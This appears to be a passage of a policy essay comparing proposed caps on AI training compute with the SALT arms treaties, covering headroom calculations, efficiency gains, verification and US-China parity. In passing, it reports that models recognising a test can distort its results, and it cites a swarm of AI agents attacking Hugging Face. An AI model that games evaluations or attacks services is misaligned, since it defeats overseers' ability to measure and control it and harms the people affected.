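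Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate the present from a point of no return, the wait adds 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the waiting period Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The proposed law would provide roughly the low end of that range if each day of waiting delayed progress by a day. Each day probably would not, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. Häggström's stronger complaint is that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too.

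A treaty could also require disclosure of large training runs without limiting them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every run above a certain size in advance and allow it to be monitored. Daley calls this weaker than a cap but still useful, because it makes surprises less damaging. It would give each side a smaller worst case to plan against, which was one of SALT's better-documented benefits. But a declaration covers only runs that are about to start, while SALT's ceilings also let each side know how large the other's force could become several years later.

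### When a cap would start to bind

Suppose governments agree on a cap somewhat above the largest current run. The time before it restrains anyone is the logarithm of the headroom, measured as a multiple of today's run, divided by the logarithm of the annual growth rate:

years until the cap binds = ln(cap ÷ today's largest run) ÷ ln(annual growth)

| Annual growth of the largest run | Cap at twice today's run | Cap at ten times today's run |
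|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 9 months | 30 months |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 20 months |
| 5-fold | 5 months | 17 months |
| 6-fold | 5 months | 15 months |

Epoch AI's central estimate is fivefold growth, with a range of four to six. The first row shows the result if runs grew only as fast as the combined computing power of AI chips sold, which rises 2.5-fold a year.

There are two reasons to expect growth to slow somewhat. Part of the growth came from longer runs, which Epoch AI estimates will reach their useful limit of about nine months around 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole, which they cannot do indefinitely. Even in the slowest case, a cap with tenfold headroom would start to bind within three years, whereas the ceiling of 2,400 launchers still had not restrained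 the United States by 1985.

The three baselines for SALT can also be applied to a cap on training compute. A cap of 10^28 FLOP, for example, would be 20 times the compute used for Grok 4. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The table assumes that a developer uses a whole site for 100 days at 40 per cent of its full speed.

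| Baseline | Size of run (FLOP) | Cap of 10^28 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known run (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 20 |
| Largest run possible at Colossus 2 now | 5 × 10^27 | 1.9 |
| Largest run possible at Hyperion, January 2028 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 0.8 |
| Fivefold annual growth since Grok 4, to January 2028 | 2.8 × 10^28 | 0.4 |

A critic could say that this cap allows runs 20 times as large as the largest known one, while a defender could say that it cuts the run expected in 2028 by more than half. The middle rows are the most informative, but they show what a site could do, not what its owner intends. Actual runs could be smaller, because companies also need their data centres to serve customers, or larger, because companies can train for longer than 100 days or link several sites.

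### More ability from the same compute

SALT limited launchers while both countries added warheads to them. The closest counterpart in AI is algorithmic efficiency. Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so a model of a given ability takes less compute to produce each year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a cap on training compute would not pause progress even if it were set below the size of common training runs.

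The table assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. That is close to earlier estimates for language models, but the current rate may be higher, since Amodei reports that AI's growing role in building its successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The table shows the effect under a cap of ten times today's largest run, which is set to 1, with underlying growth of fivefold a year.

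| Years after signing | Largest run without a cap | Largest run allowed | Equivalent of the allowed run, at today's efficiency | Equivalent without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 90 | 225 |
| 3 | 125 | 10 | 270 | 3,375 |
| 4 | 625 | 10 | 810 | 50,625 |

After three years, the largest run uses 92 per cent less compute than it would have without the cap. A developer can still train a model that, at the time of signing, would have needed 270 times the compute of today's largest run. Even a cap set at exactly today's level would, after two years, allow the equivalent of a run nine times as large.

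The effect also weakens very low caps, but slowly. At the same rate of improvement, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match the run that trained Grok 4 about five and a half years after Grok 4's release, or in early 2031. MIRI's draft therefore bans some AI research as well as large runs. A research ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because researchers can develop a new method on a small computer and describe it in a few pages.

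Throw-weight limited the spread of MIRVs, as did the need to flight-test them where an adversary could observe them and to install them silo by silo. A better training method can spread to every developer within weeks, including those in countries outside the treaty. But training efficiency may improve more slowly under a cap, because developers test many of their ideas in large runs and some methods help only at large scale.

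A cap on training would also leave out the computation models use to answer questions. "Reasoning" models use more of it because they work through a problem before they respond. On Epoch AI's index of ability, the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without this feature gained 6.

A training limit would also leave a company free to run as many copies of a permitted model as its data centres can hold. Amodei's main example of danger is the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. A developer could also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly did this with Western models to produce R1, which it reportedly trained for under $6 million.

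Efficiency research is already well under way without a cap, just as most MIRV programmes began before the launcher freeze. A cap would make this research more valuable, because a developer at the limit could improve its models only through factors the cap does not count. MIRI's draft partly addresses this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models.

### Asking developers for their plans

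In 1972 the American negotiators had to judge the effect of a limit on Soviet submarines without knowing how many the Soviet navy intended to build. A government that wants to cap training runs could order companies to disclose their plans before it sets the cap. It could then check those plans against chip orders, power contracts and construction sites. Large data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so this evidence shows much of what a company will be able to train in the near future.

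Amodei's proposed risk assessments would come too late to help a regulator set a three-year cap. A company would have to complete one each time it began training a frontier model, when it had already bought the chips. The regulator would need the company's plans for all three years before setting the cap.

Companies that knew a cap was coming would have a reason to exaggerate their plans. Schlesinger told Ford that the United States could reach 2,600 launchers, although the Pentagon planned for about 2,000. A company could make a similarly generous forecast by announcing a data centre it might never finish. Dodge and Hochberg note that Stargate, a $500 billion project that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, has fallen well behind its promised spending. Past spending and signed contracts are therefore better evidence than announcements.

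Knowing the plans does not make a low cap acceptable to those who have to agree to it. Ford's advisers had a fair idea of both countries' launcher plans and accepted 2,400 anyway. Publishing the plans would still have let the public see how much the ceiling limited them. If a government had to publish its developers' planned training runs next to a proposed cap, it would find it harder to present a cap above all of them as a sacrifice.

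### A cap that falls over time

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a fixed cap loosens at the same rate. To hold the permitted level of ability steady, governments would have to lower the cap by two-thirds each year. Starting from 10^28 FLOP, it would fall to 3.3 × 10^27 after one year and 3.7 × 10^26 after three, which is less than the compute used for Grok 4. Developers could then no longer use their data centres for a single large run, though they could still use them to serve customers.

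Finke instead assumes the limit will rise gradually, with each increase allowed once the parties have met an agreed condition, such as progress in safety research. He surveyed nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit.

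A treaty could lower the cap automatically each year by the estimated gain in efficiency, unless the parties agreed that better safety methods justified keeping the cap unchanged or raising it. The parties would argue over the estimate, and a developer that had found a large improvement would have a strong incentive to hide it. A formula based on tests of what models can do might be harder to evade, although models that recognise a test can distort the results.

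The Soviet Union never made the reduction scheduled in SALT II, because the treaty did not come into force. Reductions in a compute cap should therefore begin soon after signing and not depend on a second agreement. The 1972 agreement required six months' notice of withdrawal. Finke suggests four months for AI, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took that long. In four months, a developer on the current trend would increase its largest training run by about 70 per cent.

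### Equal caps for unequal countries

Any equal cap on the United States and China would repeat Ford's problem at Vladivostok. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Freezing each country at its own level would therefore probably fail, as an unequal launcher limit failed with Congress.

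Finke assumes that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. If the whole gap came from compute, China's largest training run would be about 40 per cent of the size of the American one. Under a common cap at today's American level, the United States would have to stop increasing the size of its runs at once, while China caught up in seven months. Under a cap ten times higher, the United States would reach the limit in 17 months and China in 24. In both cases the United States would lose its lead in run size and keep only the leads that the cap does not cover.

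An American government might accept this if it expected to stay ahead in efficiency, as Nixon expected to stay ahead in warheads. But methods are easier to copy than missiles, so that lead could be shorter than the American lead in MIRVs was.

### Where the comparison with SALT breaks down

Few writers on AI discuss SALT by name. The survey *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) names treaties including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, START and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. All four banned or reduced weapons, so they are poor models for a limit set above existing plans. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on more than a dozen agreements but covers only verification.

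ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, written in May 2024 after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI, is an exception. It asks whether the two countries need "more SALT" and notes that American advances in quality mattered more once treaties had limited the number of weapons. It argues that nuclear capabilities had levelled off by the 1970s, while AI gains new abilities every few months. It calls the idea that either country would restrain its own development before a plateau "absurd", but sees some value in talks that make development more transparent. Since then, one leading company has delayed a training run and others have backed pacing, so "absurd" now looks too strong for companies, though no government has yet shown such restraint.

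The largest difference is that training compute has not plateaued. Launcher totals were nearly flat from 1975 to 1985. If the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year, it would increase by a factor of almost ten million over ten years. It can't grow that fast for so long, but even three more years would mean a factor of 125. Headroom that lasted for the whole life of a SALT ceiling would disappear within months under a compute cap. This favours the defenders of high caps, since a cap that looks harmless at signing could soon be strict. However, that depends on governments not raising the cap when companies approach it, and those companies would have every reason to ask for an increase.

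The limits also apply to different things. SALT limited a stock of launchers, so a country at the ceiling had to retire one to add another. A cap on training runs limits the size of each run but not the number a developer carries out, and finished models stay available. A launcher also has little use outside war, while the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, as Dodge and Hochberg point out. A cap would therefore impose a loss on consumers and businesses that a limit on missiles did not.

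Dodge and Hochberg conclude that arms control's "count-and-cap" method cannot work for AI, because countries compete over computing time, trained models, talent and electricity, none of which inspectors can limit. They also expect China to cheat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that training runs are far easier to conceal than other technologies that treaties have covered.

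They are right about talent and about trained models, which anyone with a copy can store on ordinary disks. They go too far on computing time. Daley observes that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could require operators to produce records of how they used their chips. This is a reasonable basis for limiting a run that needs a million chips, but it weakens each year as efficiency gains let developers do the same work with fewer chips.

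Daley draws on arms control for verification methods but doubts that its strategic logic applies to AI. Some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that it could not escape destruction, so a few more missiles were worth little. If a short lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have no comparable reason to stop. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* raises a related concern, that the United States would restrain its companies and China would not reciprocate. It argues against enforceable limits and instead recommends talks modeled on the Cold War hotline. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes a wider split between those who find nuclear comparisons helpful and those who think they distract from what is new about AI.

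Finally, private companies carry out the largest training runs, whereas governments owned the missiles that SALT limited. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, both limited only by money and physics. A treaty would address the race between the superpowers, and each government would then need domestic law to bind its companies.

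In 1974 Ford felt pressure to build up to the ceiling for the sake of national standing. Private ownership weakens that pressure in AI, since a company trains a larger model when it expects customers or investors to pay for it. But commercial competition also pushes companies to build, and an industry that can raise money from investors has no equivalent of Congress's reluctance to spend, which kept American launchers well below 2,400. AI training runs are therefore much less likely to stay below a ceiling than launcher numbers were under SALT. Companies also cannot easily restrain one another by agreement. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and would need government support, so even developers that would welcome a common limit may have to wait for a state to impose it.
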